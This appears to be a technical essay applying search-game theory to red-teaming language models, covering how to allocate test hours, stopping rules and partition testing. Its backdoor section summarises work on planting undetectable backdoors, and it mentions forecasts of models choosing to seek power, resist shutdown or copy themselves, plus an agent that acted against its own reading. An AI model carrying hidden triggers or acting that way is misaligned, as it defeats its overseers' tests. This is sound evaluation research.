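When time can be divided freely, the searcher gains nothing by randomizing. At location 3, 40 hours give a 63.2% chance of success. A searcher who tossed a coin between 30 and 50 hours would succeed with probability 52.8% or 71.3%, which averages 62.1%. The average is lower because each extra hour adds less than the hour before, so cutting ten hours lowers the chance of success by more than adding ten hours raises it. For any random mixture of plans, spending the average number of hours at each location is at least as good at every location. Iida and colleagues show that the searcher's best plan is unique and not random. *Discrete Search Allocation Game with Energy Constraints*, by Hohzaki, Iida and Komiya, uses the same property of diminishing returns to rule out randomizing against a target that moves and has limited energy.

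When looks can't be divided, the searcher may need to randomize because the looks may not split evenly between locations. Suppose there are two identical locations with α = 1/2 and time for three looks. A fixed plan that gives one location two looks and the other one guarantees a 50% chance of detection. Tossing a coin to decide which location gets the extra look raises the guarantee to 62.5%. If the searcher could split that look equally between the locations, the coin toss would be unnecessary.

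The hider, by contrast, still has to randomize, because a searcher who knew the target was in location 3 would have a 73% chance of finding it within 52 hours.

### Longer, shorter and uncertain deadlines

The guarantee grows slowly as the budget increases. To reach 95%, the searcher needs T = 52 × ln 20, or about 156 hours, three times the original budget, with 6 hours at location 1, 30 at location 2 and 120 at location 3. Another 52 hours would cut the remaining 5% chance of a miss to a little under 2%. An equal split would need 359 hours to reach 95% everywhere, because location 3 needs 120 hours and the other two would receive the same.

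Each location adds its own 1/λ to the sum, so the time it adds to the search can be calculated separately. Without location 3, the searcher could guarantee a 95% chance of detection in 36 hours instead of 156. An evaluator who finds 156 hours too long might look for a better way to test location 3 before cutting time elsewhere. Doubling its detection rate would reduce the total to 96 hours.

The shares of time do not depend on T. A searcher who keeps to the proportions 1:5:20 from the start therefore has the best possible guarantee whenever the search stops. If an earlier launch cut the search to 26 hours, this searcher would have a 39% chance at every location. A searcher who had planned to finish locations 1 and 2 before starting on location 3 would have only 14 hours for location 3, and a 30% chance there.

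Clarkson reports Gittins's proof that, in continuous time, the shares that do well against a deadline also minimize the average search time against the best hider. That average is Σ(1/λ), or 52 hours here. A failed search leaves the relative probabilities of the locations unchanged, because the target would have escaped detection with the same probability wherever it was hidden. The searcher therefore never has a reason to favour one location. In the game with whole looks, the hider can only approximate this state.

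### What finding nothing shows

The game assumes that there is a flaw to find. An evaluator can't assume that. Let π be the probability, before testing, that a flaw exists, and let D be the probability that the search finds it if it does. The search then has three possible outcomes. It finds a flaw with probability πD, it misses one with probability π(1 − D), and there is nothing to find with probability 1 − π. A fruitless search rules out only the first, so the probability that a flaw exists becomes

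π(1 − D)/(1 − πD).

From a prior of 50%, a fruitless search of 52 hours leaves about 27%, and one of 156 hours leaves about 5%. The prior matters a great deal:

| Probability of a flaw before testing | After 52 fruitless hours | After 156 fruitless hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 27% | 5% |
| 90% | 77% | 31% |
| 99% | 97% | 83% |

The bottom row is plausible. Someone who shares OpenAI's view of universal jailbreaks and finds none in a 52-hour test has learned very little about whether one exists, though perhaps something about how hard it is to find.

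The arithmetic is simpler with odds, the probability that a flaw exists divided by the probability that it doesn't. A fruitless search multiplies the odds by 1 − D. With the equalized plan, that factor is exp(−T/52), so reducing the odds to a chosen level takes

T = 52 × ln(starting odds/final odds).

Going from 50% to 5% takes 153 hours, and going from 50% to 1% takes 239 hours. Someone who starts at 90% needs 267 hours to reach 5%.

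This calculation can use a single D because the searcher has made the chance of success the same at every location. Otherwise, as Hong (2026) explains in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, a searcher can use prior probabilities for the locations to calculate a subjective chance of success, but the true chance depends on where the target is. A plan that maximizes the subjective chance can have a lower true chance than some other plan. For example, if any flaw would be in location 3, a fruitless search with the equal split of 52 hours leaves its probability at 39%, not 27%. With the equalized plan, the evaluator needs a prior for whether a flaw exists but not for where it is. The answer still depends on the detection rates, which Hong also takes as known.

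A method may be unable to find some flaws however long the search lasts. Garnaev (2000), in *Allocation Games*, allows for this by capping the chance of detection at each location below 100%. Suppose the cap at location 3 is 80%, perhaps because one flaw in five needs a kind of attack that the testers don't know. The best guarantee after 52 hours then falls from 63% to 53%, and no amount of searching can raise it above 80%. If the prior probability of a flaw is 50% and location 3 is the only place it could be, even an endless search that found nothing would leave a 17% probability of a flaw.

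A clean record also covers only the behaviour that the testers defined. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) reports a rule that applied in all 456 recorded runs of AI agents and was never violated. If the runs were independent and typical of real use, a standard calculation would put the violation rate below about 0.7% with 95% confidence. But groups of runs shared a task, and the evaluation had no distribution of real use to compare them with. Another rule, which told agents to check usage before refuelling, was also never violated in 181 runs, but in one of them the agent checked usage and then refuelled contrary to its own reading.

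### When to stop

If the team has already paid for its hours and has no other use for them, it should search until the deadline. Otherwise, each extra hour costs money or takes time from other work, and at some point another hour of searching no longer justifies the expense or the lost time.

Let R be the value of finding the flaw before release, measured in hours of testing, and let q be the current probability that a flaw exists. If a flaw exists, the equalized search has about a 1/52 chance of finding it in the next hour, however long the search has already lasted. The next hour is worth about qR/52 hours of testing, so the evaluator should continue as long as this is more than the hour it takes, which means as long as q is greater than 52/R. The evaluator only needs to look one hour ahead, because q only falls while the search finds nothing, which makes later hours worth even less.

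With a prior of 50%, if finding the flaw is worth 1,000 hours of testing, the evaluator should stop when q falls to 5.2%, after about 151 hours. If finding it is worth 200 hours, the evaluator should stop at 26%, after about 54 hours. If finding it is worth less than 104 hours, the search is not worth starting.

The evaluator eventually stops this search because there may be no flaw to find. If the evaluator knew that a flaw existed, the chance of finding it in the next hour would stay at 1/52, and a search worth starting would be worth continuing until it succeeded. Iida and colleagues find a stopping point even for a target that certainly exists, because their searcher commits to the total search effort in advance. In the running example, their formula becomes 52 × ln(R/52) hours, or about 154 hours when R is 1,000. An evaluator who has to book testers in advance makes a similar commitment,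 but without knowing whether a flaw exists. With a prior of 50%, πR replaces R in the formula, and the evaluator should book about 118 hours.

The same paper gives a less obvious reason not to start, which is that a target may be worth looking for only if its location is known. Suppose R is 45 hours. If the searcher knew the target was in location 3, finding it would take 40 hours on average, and the other locations would take less, so searching would be worthwhile in each case. But by randomizing among all three locations, the hider can make the search take more time on average than it returns, whatever the searcher does. Searching is worthwhile only if R is more than 52 hours.

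Flaws also differ in importance, so an evaluator has to be careful about what the payoff measures. In the model of Iida and colleagues, the searcher earns a reward that depends on the location, and the hider tries to keep the expected reward low. Suppose the reward at location 3 is twice as large as elsewhere and the searcher spends all 52 hours. The hider is then reluctant to use location 3, and the searcher spends only 24 hours there. The chance of detection is 45% at location 3 and 90% at each of the other two. But a red team usually cares about the harm from a flaw it misses. If that harm is twice as large at location 3, the searcher should equalize the expected harm across locations, which means spending about 46 hours at location 3. The chance of detection becomes 69% there and 37% at each of the others. Doubling the stakes at a location can therefore raise or lower the hours spent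 there, depending on whether the stakes are the reward for finding a flaw or the harm from missing it.

The value of finding a flaw before release depends on what would happen if it were missed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) accepts that red-teaming cannot guarantee complete coverage. It recommends reducing risk to an acceptable level, documenting the remaining uncertainty, and preparing to monitor the system and respond to incidents. Good monitoring lowers R, because someone would probably notice the flaw and repair it soon after release. If monitoring cut R from 1,000 hours to 500, the evaluator with a 50% prior could stop after about 112 hours without finding a flaw, instead of 151.

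## What counts as a location in an input space

The calculations so far have taken the three locations as given, but an input space has no locations until the evaluator divides it up. The locations must be separate, as the game's first premise requires, and the evaluator must list all of them in advance.

The most damaging mistake is to leave a location off the list. Clarkson and colleagues proved that adding a location always raises the value of the game, because an optimal hider uses every location. An evaluator who omits one therefore underestimates the search time. If the search has a deadline, the guaranteed chance of finding the hider falls to zero, as it did for the evaluator who always tested the same five topics.

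The evaluator could complete the list by adding a location for "everything else", but tests of such a vague region would rarely find anything. If a look there takes four hours and has a 1% chance of finding a flaw that is present, its t/α is 400 hours, which raises the total in the running example from 52 hours to 452. The evaluator would then spend 88% of the time on the part of the space they understand least, and the guarantee after 52 hours would fall from 63% to 11%.

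### The partitions evaluators use

In an interview for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), one practitioner called red-teaming "a very hard exploration problem" because the search space is every possible combination of text. Evaluators make this space manageable by sorting inputs, usually by harm topic, language, type of task or style of interaction.

Harm topics are a common choice. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety benchmark from MLCommons with 12 hazard categories, such as violent crimes, privacy and specialised advice. The official test has 1,000 prompts in each category, which is the equal-looks plan. Each prompt belongs to one category, but the model's response may be unacceptable under a different category or under several. Annotators only have to decide whether a response is unacceptable under any of them. That is sensible for grading a model, but a tester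 who looks in one location can find a flaw that belongs to another. The first release also left out conversations of more than one turn and expert attackers who adapt to the model's responses, so the list of locations was incomplete.

Languages overlap less, although users can mix them. But one flaw can exist in several languages. MLCommons planned French, Hindi and Chinese versions of its test and allowed suppliers to translate prompts from English, so the same harmful request could appear in four languages.

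Kim and colleagues divide the space by type of task, with coding, medicine and law as examples. They point out that many tasks have several parts, and that it is unclear how to represent a weakness that involves more than one of them. For example, a model that writes software for a hospital is working in both coding and medicine.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, propose what may be the most careful partition of styles of interaction. It covers prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker slips into the text a model reads, and sorts them into six classes by how they get the model to follow the instruction. The definitions of the classes do not overlap, but real attacks usually combine techniques from several of them. Damianakis and Psounis treat the completeness of their list as a hypothesis that a new attack could refute. They found that common benchmarks leave parts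 of the space untested, and that attackers in one public competition favoured methods that those benchmarks undersample.

*Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990), a paper on software testing, describes two ways to turn overlapping groups into a true partition. The tester can make each overlap its own location or merge all the groups that overlap. Merging may leave a single location that covers everything. Separating the overlaps creates many more locations. For example, if attacks can combine six classes freely, there are 63 combinations.

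Crossing several labels has the same effect. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) measures coverage across policy categories and languages together. With 12 topics, four languages and two kinds of user, an evaluator would have 96 locations and need a search time and a detection probability for each.

### Flaws that span several locations

A flaw in several locations is easier to find than a flaw in only one. Suppose there are ten locations, the searcher checks them in a random order, and the searcher always recognizes the flaw when looking in a location that has it. A flaw in one location takes 5.5 looks to find on average, while a flaw in three takes 2.75. In the search order, the three flawed locations divide the other seven into four groups: one before the first flawed location, one between the first and second, one between the second and third, and one after the third. By symmetry, each group contains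 7/4 locations on average, so the searcher checks an average of 1.75 locations without the flaw before finding it on the next look.

The same holds when an evaluator can search the right location and still miss the flaw. In the running example, an evaluator who spends 2, 10 and 40 hours on the three locations misses a flaw in any one of them with probability 1/e. If a flaw is in two locations, and is as easy to find in each as a flaw that is only there, the evaluator misses it with probability 1/e² and so finds it 86% of the time. The evaluator finds a flaw in all three 95% of the time. The hider therefore gains nothing by putting the flaw in extra locations, and the evaluator is still guaranteed at least a 63% chance of finding it.

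This guarantee may be wasteful, however, if the evaluator is looking only for universal jailbreaks. An evaluator can find a jailbreak that works in all three locations by searching only the quickest one. Six hours at location 1 give a 95% chance of finding it, the same as 52 hours of the equalized plan. The best plan for universal flaws therefore spends all its time at location 1, where the equalized plan spends 4%. An evaluator who worries about both kinds of flaw and has a fixed deadline can keep the equalized division but do the two hours at location 1 first, which gives a 63% chance of finding a universal flaw in those two hours. A repair made at location 1 may not work elsewhere, though.

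Some flaws appear only when an input combines two labels. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice only in Hindi. If an evaluator divides medical questions equally among four languages, the chance of detecting the flaw on each look is a quarter of what it would be if every question were in Hindi. A finer partition would let the evaluator target that combination but would also add three others to search.

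### Cutting a location in two

Location 3 in the running example consists of long tasks in which the model uses tools. Suppose the evaluator splits it into equal halves, one of tasks with a web browser and one of tasks with files. Does the advice change?

Splitting a region into two equal halves doesn't change the total t/α or the region's share of the time if looks are random draws from the region. Suppose the halves are browser tasks and file tasks, and the flaw is in the browser tasks. Half of the looks at the whole region went to file tasks and could not have found it, so a look at browser tasks alone succeeds with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1. Each half now has a t/α of 4/0.2 = 20 hours. The total is still 2 + 10 + 20 + 20 = 52 hours, and the two halves together still get 77% of the time.

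Unequal parts give the same result. If a part receives a share f of the random draws, a look aimed only at that part finds a flaw there with probability α/f. Its t/α is therefore f times the figure for the whole region. Since the shares add up to 1, the parts' values of t/α add up to the original figure.

If the evaluator instead copies the old detection probability of 0.1 to both halves, each half seems to need 40 hours, so the total rises to 92 hours and the region's share of the time rises to 87%. The table shows the effect on a 52-hour search.

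| Location | Hours with measured probabilities | Chance of detection | Hours with copied probabilities | True chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 63% | 1.1 | 43% |
| 2 | 10 | 63% | 5.7 | 43% |
| 3, browser tasks | 20 | 63% | 22.6 | 68% |
| 3, file tasks | 20 | 63% | 22.6 | 68% |

The guarantee has fallen from 63% to 43%, even though the model and the tests are the same in both cases. With ten new labels instead of two, it would fall to 12%. A team that divides one topic finely because it knows that topic well could lower its guarantee this way without noticing.

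A detection probability of 0.1 could be right for both the whole region and each half if the flaw were in both halves, or if every look tested both at once, as a long task that uses a browser and files might. In either case the halves are not separate locations, so the evaluator should not count them as two. Detection probabilities depend on how the input space is partitioned, so an evaluator who changes the partition has to measure them again.

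Splitting the region does slightly improve the chance of finding the flaw if the division fits the flaw well. Ten random looks at the whole of location 3 find the flaw with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65.1%. If the flaw lies entirely in one half, five looks at each half find it with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67.2%, because the fixed division prevents most of the looks from falling in the wrong half. If the evaluator cut the region into ten equal parts and the flaw filled exactly one of them, one look at each part would be certain to find it. But if the inputs that trigger the flaw were spread evenly over all ten parts, the chance would still be 65.1%.

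### Partition testing against random testing

Software testers have argued about this benefit since the late 1970s. Partition testing divides a program's possible inputs into subdomains and tests each one, while random testing draws inputs from the whole space. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the argument to two books. One called random testing probably the poorest method, and the other recommended it for a program's final tests.

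Duran and Ntafos compared partition testing with random testing by simulation in 1984. They found partition testing only slightly better, and thought random testing would probably be the better choice if dividing up the inputs took much effort. Hamlet and Taylor suspected that this surprising result depended on the simulation's settings, so they varied them. The original case had 25 subdomains. In each, there was a 2% chance that the program failed on nearly all inputs, and otherwise it failed on fewer than 5% of them. One test in each subdomain found a failure 75% of the time, compared with 66% for 25 random tests. In all of Hamlet and Taylor's variations, random testing was at least 80% as effective as partition testing.

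When random inputs are equally likely to fall in each subdomain, partition testing has a limited advantage over random testing. Its best case is when all the failures are in one subdomain, and random testing is then still at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, as effective. The ten-part cut of location 3 is close to this limit, since random testing has a 65.1% chance of finding a failure and partition testing is certain to find one.

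Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing gains its advantage from directing more tests to places where failures are likely, and much less from making the inputs within a subdomain all behave alike, which had been the usual aim. They proposed "suspicion testing", with extra tests for code that had failed before, that the least experienced programmer had written, or that someone on the team felt uneasy about. A red team could do the same with a model's newest tools or least tested languages. However, this relies on a guess about where the flaws are, and a hider who knew the guess would put the flaw somewhere else.

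An evaluator who doesn't want to guess where the failures are can safely allocate tests to subdomains in proportion to their sizes. In *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, Weyuker and Jeng (1991) showed mathematically that partition testing is never worse than random testing if the subdomains have equal sizes and receive equal numbers of tests. Chen and Yu later extended this to unequal sizes, showing that partition testing is at least as good as random testing, wherever the failures are, if and only if tests are allocated in this proportion.

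The search game gives the same rule when all looks take the same time t and a flaw covers m inputs wherever it is. A random draw from a location with d inputs finds a flaw there with probability α = m/d. Then t/α is proportional to d, so the equalizing division gives each location a number of looks proportional to its size.

The gains from this rule are modest. Chen and colleagues report an experiment on published programs with deliberately inserted errors. The testers used equal-sized subdomains and ran one test in each, which improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average and 27% at most.

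Much larger gains are possible when the subdomains differ greatly in size. Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, argued that earlier comparisons had favoured random testing by treating failure rates as known. If the rates are uncertain and independent, with the same expected value in each of k subdomains, partition testing can be up to k times as likely to find a fault. Suppose one of ten subdomains contains almost all the inputs. In each subdomain, there is a 1% chance that every input causes a failure and a 99% chance that none does. Ten random tests will nearly all land in the large subdomain, so they have about a 1% chance of finding a failure. One test in each subdomain has a 9.6% chance.

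Red-teaming often relies on prompts drawn from ordinary use, which might be mostly short questions in a few major languages and would rarely include a long task in a less common language.

Testing in proportion to size would do badly in that example, because nearly all the tests would go to the large subdomain. The two recommendations differ because they rest on different assumptions about the flaw. If the flaw covers a fixed number of inputs, it is harder to find in a larger location, so larger locations need more looks. If it covers every input in its location, one look is enough whatever the location's size, and each location should get the same number of looks. The search game can model both cases, since size matters only through its effect on α.

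This is fortunate, because nobody knows how to measure the size of a region of prompts. A tester who drew tokens uniformly at random would get almost entirely gibberish. In practice, a region's size depends on how the testers write or generate prompts. Two teams that use the same topic labels but different prompt generators have different detection probabilities, so they should divide their hours differently.

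Partitioning also takes time. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2014) compares random testing with an ideal method that tests each region of like-behaving inputs exactly once. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the goal is to cover 90% of a program's inputs, the ideal method is faster only if each of its tests takes less than 41 milliseconds. Real partitions are imperfect, so their tests must be faster still to beat random testing. An automated red team that takes five times as long to make each prompt fit a chosen category may do better to generate more prompts and sort them afterwards.

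Tests can also be spread out without sorting inputs into categories. Chen and colleagues describe a method that picks each new test to be far from the earlier ones, on the theory that inputs that cause failures tend to lie close together. In 9 of 12 programs, it needed far fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure, with reductions of up to 50%. It made little difference in the other three, where the failing inputs were isolated points.

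### Flaws with a rare trigger

The extreme case of an isolated point is a flaw that only one input triggers. If that input is 50 tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a uniform random draw finds it with probability 10⁻²⁵⁰. A machine that had tested a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have had less than one chance in 10²²³ of finding it. Partitioning the space without knowledge of the trigger can't help. Cutting the space in half, for example, doubles the detection probability in the half that contains the input, but there are now two halves to search, so the total t/α stays the same.

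Testers don't choose tokens at random, so they might guess a trigger that has some meaning. The harder case is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone builds into a model and that a secret trigger activates. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested two ways of looking for backdoors in six language models. Sending the same prompt repeatedly succeeded for only 1 of 120 combinations of prompt and model, while feeding each model's output back to it as the next input exposed backdoors in five of the six.

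Other backdoors cannot feasibly be found by testing. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can put such a backdoor into any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Even a tester who can query both the original and the altered model cannot feasibly find an input on which the two differ. Yet anyone with the secret key can turn any input into a trigger by changing it slightly. In the search game, this flaw is close to every input in every location, but its detection probability is practically zero in all of them. Being in many locations makes a flaw easier to find only if a look at one of them has a reasonable chance of success.

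The proof relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce. It therefore assumes that secure signature schemes exist and that testers have realistic computing power. It concerns a backdoor that the trainer hides on purpose. It doesn't show that flaws left by accident in ordinary training are this hard to find, and the jailbreaks that UK AISI found within hours were clearly easier to find.

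Reading the model's parameters may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for some simple kinds of model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to standard image classifiers, assuming that a certain statistical problem is hard. In the paper's experiments, three existing detection methods did little better than guessing. Choudhary and colleagues note that others have extended the theory to language models, but with a cryptographic tool that is still impractical.

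A defender may have a better chance of recognising a trigger when someone uses it than of finding it by search. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which an attacker alters a model to behave differently on one trigger and almost nowhere else. The defender receives a single input and must decide whether it is the trigger. The defender can win if the models are simple enough relative to how rarely the altered one behaves differently, although for very general models the necessary computation may be infeasible. This result also depends on the trigger being random. If the attacker could choose it, as the hider chooses a location in a search game, planting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy.

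Giving such backdoors their own location would create the same problem as "everything else", but in a more extreme form. With a detection probability near zero, the location would take almost the whole budget and still offer almost no guarantee. It makes more sense to leave these backdoors out of the division of hours and reduce the risk in other ways. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the trainer prove that the training followed the agreed procedure, or adding random noise to inputs to disrupt triggers, though neither gives complete protection.

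## Search time and detection probability in tests of a model

After choosing a list of locations, an evaluator needs a search time and a detection probability for each. The running example uses invented values, but a real evaluator would have to measure them. The attack success rate, the figure evaluators most often have, does not measure either quantity.

### Success rates and detection probabilities

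The attack success rate is the share of attempts that make a model misbehave. Lidbetter defines the detection probability α as the probability that a search finds the target, given that the target is in the location searched. If a location contains a flaw with probability p, a search there finds it with probability pα, so the success rate depends on both how common flaws are and how easy they are to find.

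Suppose a team tests 100 topics once each and finds ten failures. This 10% success rate could mean that 20 of the topics contain a flaw and each test has a 50% chance of exposing it, or that all 100 contain a flaw and each test has a 10% chance. But if ten tests of a topic find no failure, the probability that it contains a flaw is about 0.02% in the first case and still 100% in the second.

Success rates are also hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that a success rate estimates a quantity that depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the testers draw from, and the conditions of the attack. It also depends on how the testers combine several attempts into one result. They imagine a new attack method with a success rate of 65% and an older one with 40%. The higher rate doesn't show that the new method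 is better. If it counts a request as a success when any of ten tries works, each try could have only a 10% chance of working, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ is about 65%. An evaluator who took 65% as the detection probability for location 3 would then put its t/α at about 6 hours instead of 40.

Even when the definitions match, an average can hide large differences between requests. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The average success rate for a single try stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while individual requests' chances of success became much more varied.

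### Planting flaws to measure detection

To measure α directly, an evaluator needs a flaw they know is there. They could train a copy of the model to misbehave on certain inputs in location 3, mix it with unaltered copies, and give them all to testers who don't know which is which. The share of looks at the altered copy that expose the planted flaw is an estimate of α. Reports of the same flaw in the unaltered copies give an estimate of the false alarm rate.

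Flaws that testers have already found in other models would take less work to use, but they are a biased sample. Suppose that half of all flaws are easy to find, with a detection probability of 0.19 per look, and the other half are hard, with a probability of 0.01. After ten looks, testers will have found 88% of the easy flaws and about 10% of the hard ones, so 90% of the flaws on record are easy. The average detection probability is 0.17 for the recorded flaws but 0.1 for all flaws. An evaluator who relied on that record would overrate the tests, and the error would be largest where the tests were weakest.

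Planting avoids this bias but takes time. If 100 looks at planted flaws in location 3 produce ten detections, a 95% confidence interval for α runs from roughly 5% to 18%. Across that range, the equalized plan's 40 hours in location 3 would have between a 39% and an 83% chance of finding a flaw there. Those 100 looks would take 400 hours, almost eight times the evaluator's time budget. Spending that long makes sense only if several evaluations can share the result, but a detection probability from one model may not hold for the next.

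A planted flaw, which someone trains into a model on purpose, may also respond to a narrower or wider set of inputs than a flaw that training leaves by accident. Planting therefore gives a reliable α for the planted kind of flaw, and an evaluator has to argue separately that this α applies to other kinds.

### One prompt, sampled many times

The game also assumes that α is the same on every look and that looks are independent. Both assumptions hold when a tester sends the same prompt repeatedly, each time in a new conversation with the same settings. The model draws its output at random from the same distribution every time, so earlier failures have no effect on the next attempt.

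In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one output shows the behaviour in question. They found that many prompts a model nearly always refused had small but non-zero elicitation probabilities, often below 1%. At 1%, a tester would need 299 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

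For a single prompt, the elicitation probability is α. It also contains information that is lost in the search game, where all failed looks count the same. Two prompts that both produce nothing in ten tries may have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion. Jones and colleagues use such differences to forecast model failures.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while users send billions a day. A dangerous prompt that turns up once in a million will probably appear only after launch. Jones and colleagues use the worst prompts in a small set to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a large set will be.

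They begin by converting each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the share of prompts above a high score falls exponentially as the score rises:

ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. The score that only one prompt in n exceeds then comes from setting the left side to −ln n and solving for ψ.

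The formula implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so it should shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase. The forecast is about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. Testers can make this forecast even if none of the 1,000 prompts elicited the behavior during the test.

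The theory allows two other shapes for the tail. Jones and colleagues support this one with an informal analogy to how a language model's errors shrink during training, and with their experiments.

For the main experiments, they generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 harmful chemical and biological topics. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, on two Claude models of the time and their base versions. To keep costs down, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could compute without sampling. Another experiment used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and multiple-choice questions about whether the model would seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in each test set.

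The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, harmful topics | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, harmful topics | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |
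| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50, but 72% of those forecasts came within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large errors accounts for much of the average. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten. For a set of 10,000, increasing the test prompts from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error from 2.15 to 1.29.

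Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they falsely reassure a developer. Forecasts from the extreme-value method were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller but more realistic test, in which they sampled at least 100 outputs for each prompt and checked them for useful information. The method's average error for the highest elicitation probability was 0.17. When no test prompt reached an elicitation probability of 50% but a prompt in the larger set did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

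None of these forecasts went beyond a thousandfold increase in prompts, which is far less than the increase from a test to a billion users. They also assume that prompts after launch come from the same source as the test prompts, which would be false if an attacker studied the model and adapted. Each forecast depends on only ten prompts, so a different test set of the same size can give a noticeably different forecast.

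### Dividing compute between two red-teaming models

The same paper includes an experiment that closely resembles the evaluator's problem. A red-teamer with a fixed compute budget wants to find the prompt with the highest elicitation probability, and can use either of two models to write prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes better prompts, but Claude 3.5 Haiku is assumed to be 10 to 100 times cheaper. The red-teamer tries 100 to 1,000 prompts from each model, forecasts how well each model would do with the whole budget, and picks one.

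Across 223 combinations of budget, price and test size, the forecasts were right about which model would do better 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. The gain is small, but in many cases the two models did about equally well, so a wrong choice made little difference. When the results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. In one example, Sonnet's prompts were better and improved faster as their number grew, but ten times as many prompts from Haiku still did better, as forecast.

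The choice trades off α against t, as in the search index. Unlike in the game, the red-teamer gives the whole budget to one model and success is a matter of degree. The experiment gives no evidence that such forecasts could divide hours well among topics or languages, but a team could test that in the same way.

### Differences within a region

Prompts in the same region can differ in how likely they are to expose the flaw. Suppose half the prompts in location 3 have a 19% chance and half have a 1% chance. If the tester draws a new prompt at random for each look, each look has a 10% chance, and ten looks find the flaw 65% of the time, as the simple formula predicts. If the tester draws one prompt at random and sends it ten times, the chance of finding the flaw is 88% with the first kind of prompt and 10% with the second, an average of 49%. Drawing two prompts and sending each five times raises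 the average to 58%. A tester who wants to find a flaw somewhere in a region should therefore vary the prompts, although measuring one prompt's elicitation probability requires repeating it.

New prompts don't help if the uncertainty is about the flaw itself. A tester rarely knows whether a flaw is easy for their methods to find. Suppose α is the same for every look at location 3, and is equally likely to be 0.19 or 0.01. If the flaw is there, the tester has a 49% chance of finding it in ten looks, whichever prompts they choose. If the flaw is there but ten looks have failed to find it, there is an 88% probability that it is the hard kind, and the chance of finding it on the next look has fallen from 10% to 3%.

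High confidence therefore takes much more time when α is uncertain. A 95% chance of detection takes 29 looks with a fixed α of 0.1, but 230 with the uncertain α. At four hours per look, the total rises from 116 hours to 920.

The index rule still works when the chance of detection falls from one look to the next. Taking the steepest of Black's triangles first requires only that each location's triangles become flatter with each look, and they do whether α is fixed or uncertain. When α is uncertain, the evaluator only has to replace (1 − α)^m·α in the index with its average over the possible values of α.

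In the example, the index of location 3 starts where it did before but falls faster. After ten failed looks, it is less than half what a fixed α of 0.1 would give, so the searcher leaves location 3 sooner. Later, when only the hard kind of flaw is still plausible, the index falls by just 1% with each look and the searcher keeps coming back. In the long run, the searcher spends 97% of the time at location 3, compared with 78.5% in the original example.

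The index rule can fail when the chance of finding a flaw rises with repeated looks. OpenAI's preference for outside testers with experience of earlier launches suggests that this chance does rise as testers learn how a model behaves in a new area. Suppose a flaw is equally likely to be in either of two locations, and each look takes an hour. At location A, every look has a 20% chance of finding a flaw that is there. At location B, the first look has a 10% chance, but the tester learns enough from it to have a 60% chance on the second. With two hours available, a tester following the index rule looks at A both times and has an 18% chance of finding the flaw. Looking at B twice would give a 32% chance.

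The rule fails because it ranks B by its first look alone. B's second triangle is much steeper than its first, so the steepest-first order would require the tester to make the second look before the first. Treating the two looks as a single two-hour block fixes this. The block has a 64% chance of finding the flaw if it is there, or 32% per hour, so B comes first. The rule still works if the chance of success rises only slightly from one look to the next, because each look happens only if the earlier ones fail. If one look has a 10% chance, the next look's chance would have to exceed 11.1% for the rule to fail.

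Learning also changes how a tester should spread effort. Suppose both locations were like B and the tester had two hours. Spending one hour on each would give a 10% chance of finding the flaw, while spending both hours on one location chosen by coin toss would give a 32% chance, wherever the flaw was. Randomizing gained nothing when hours were divisible because returns diminished, but when returns increase, it can be better to concentrate on one location chosen at random.

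### Time to the first failure

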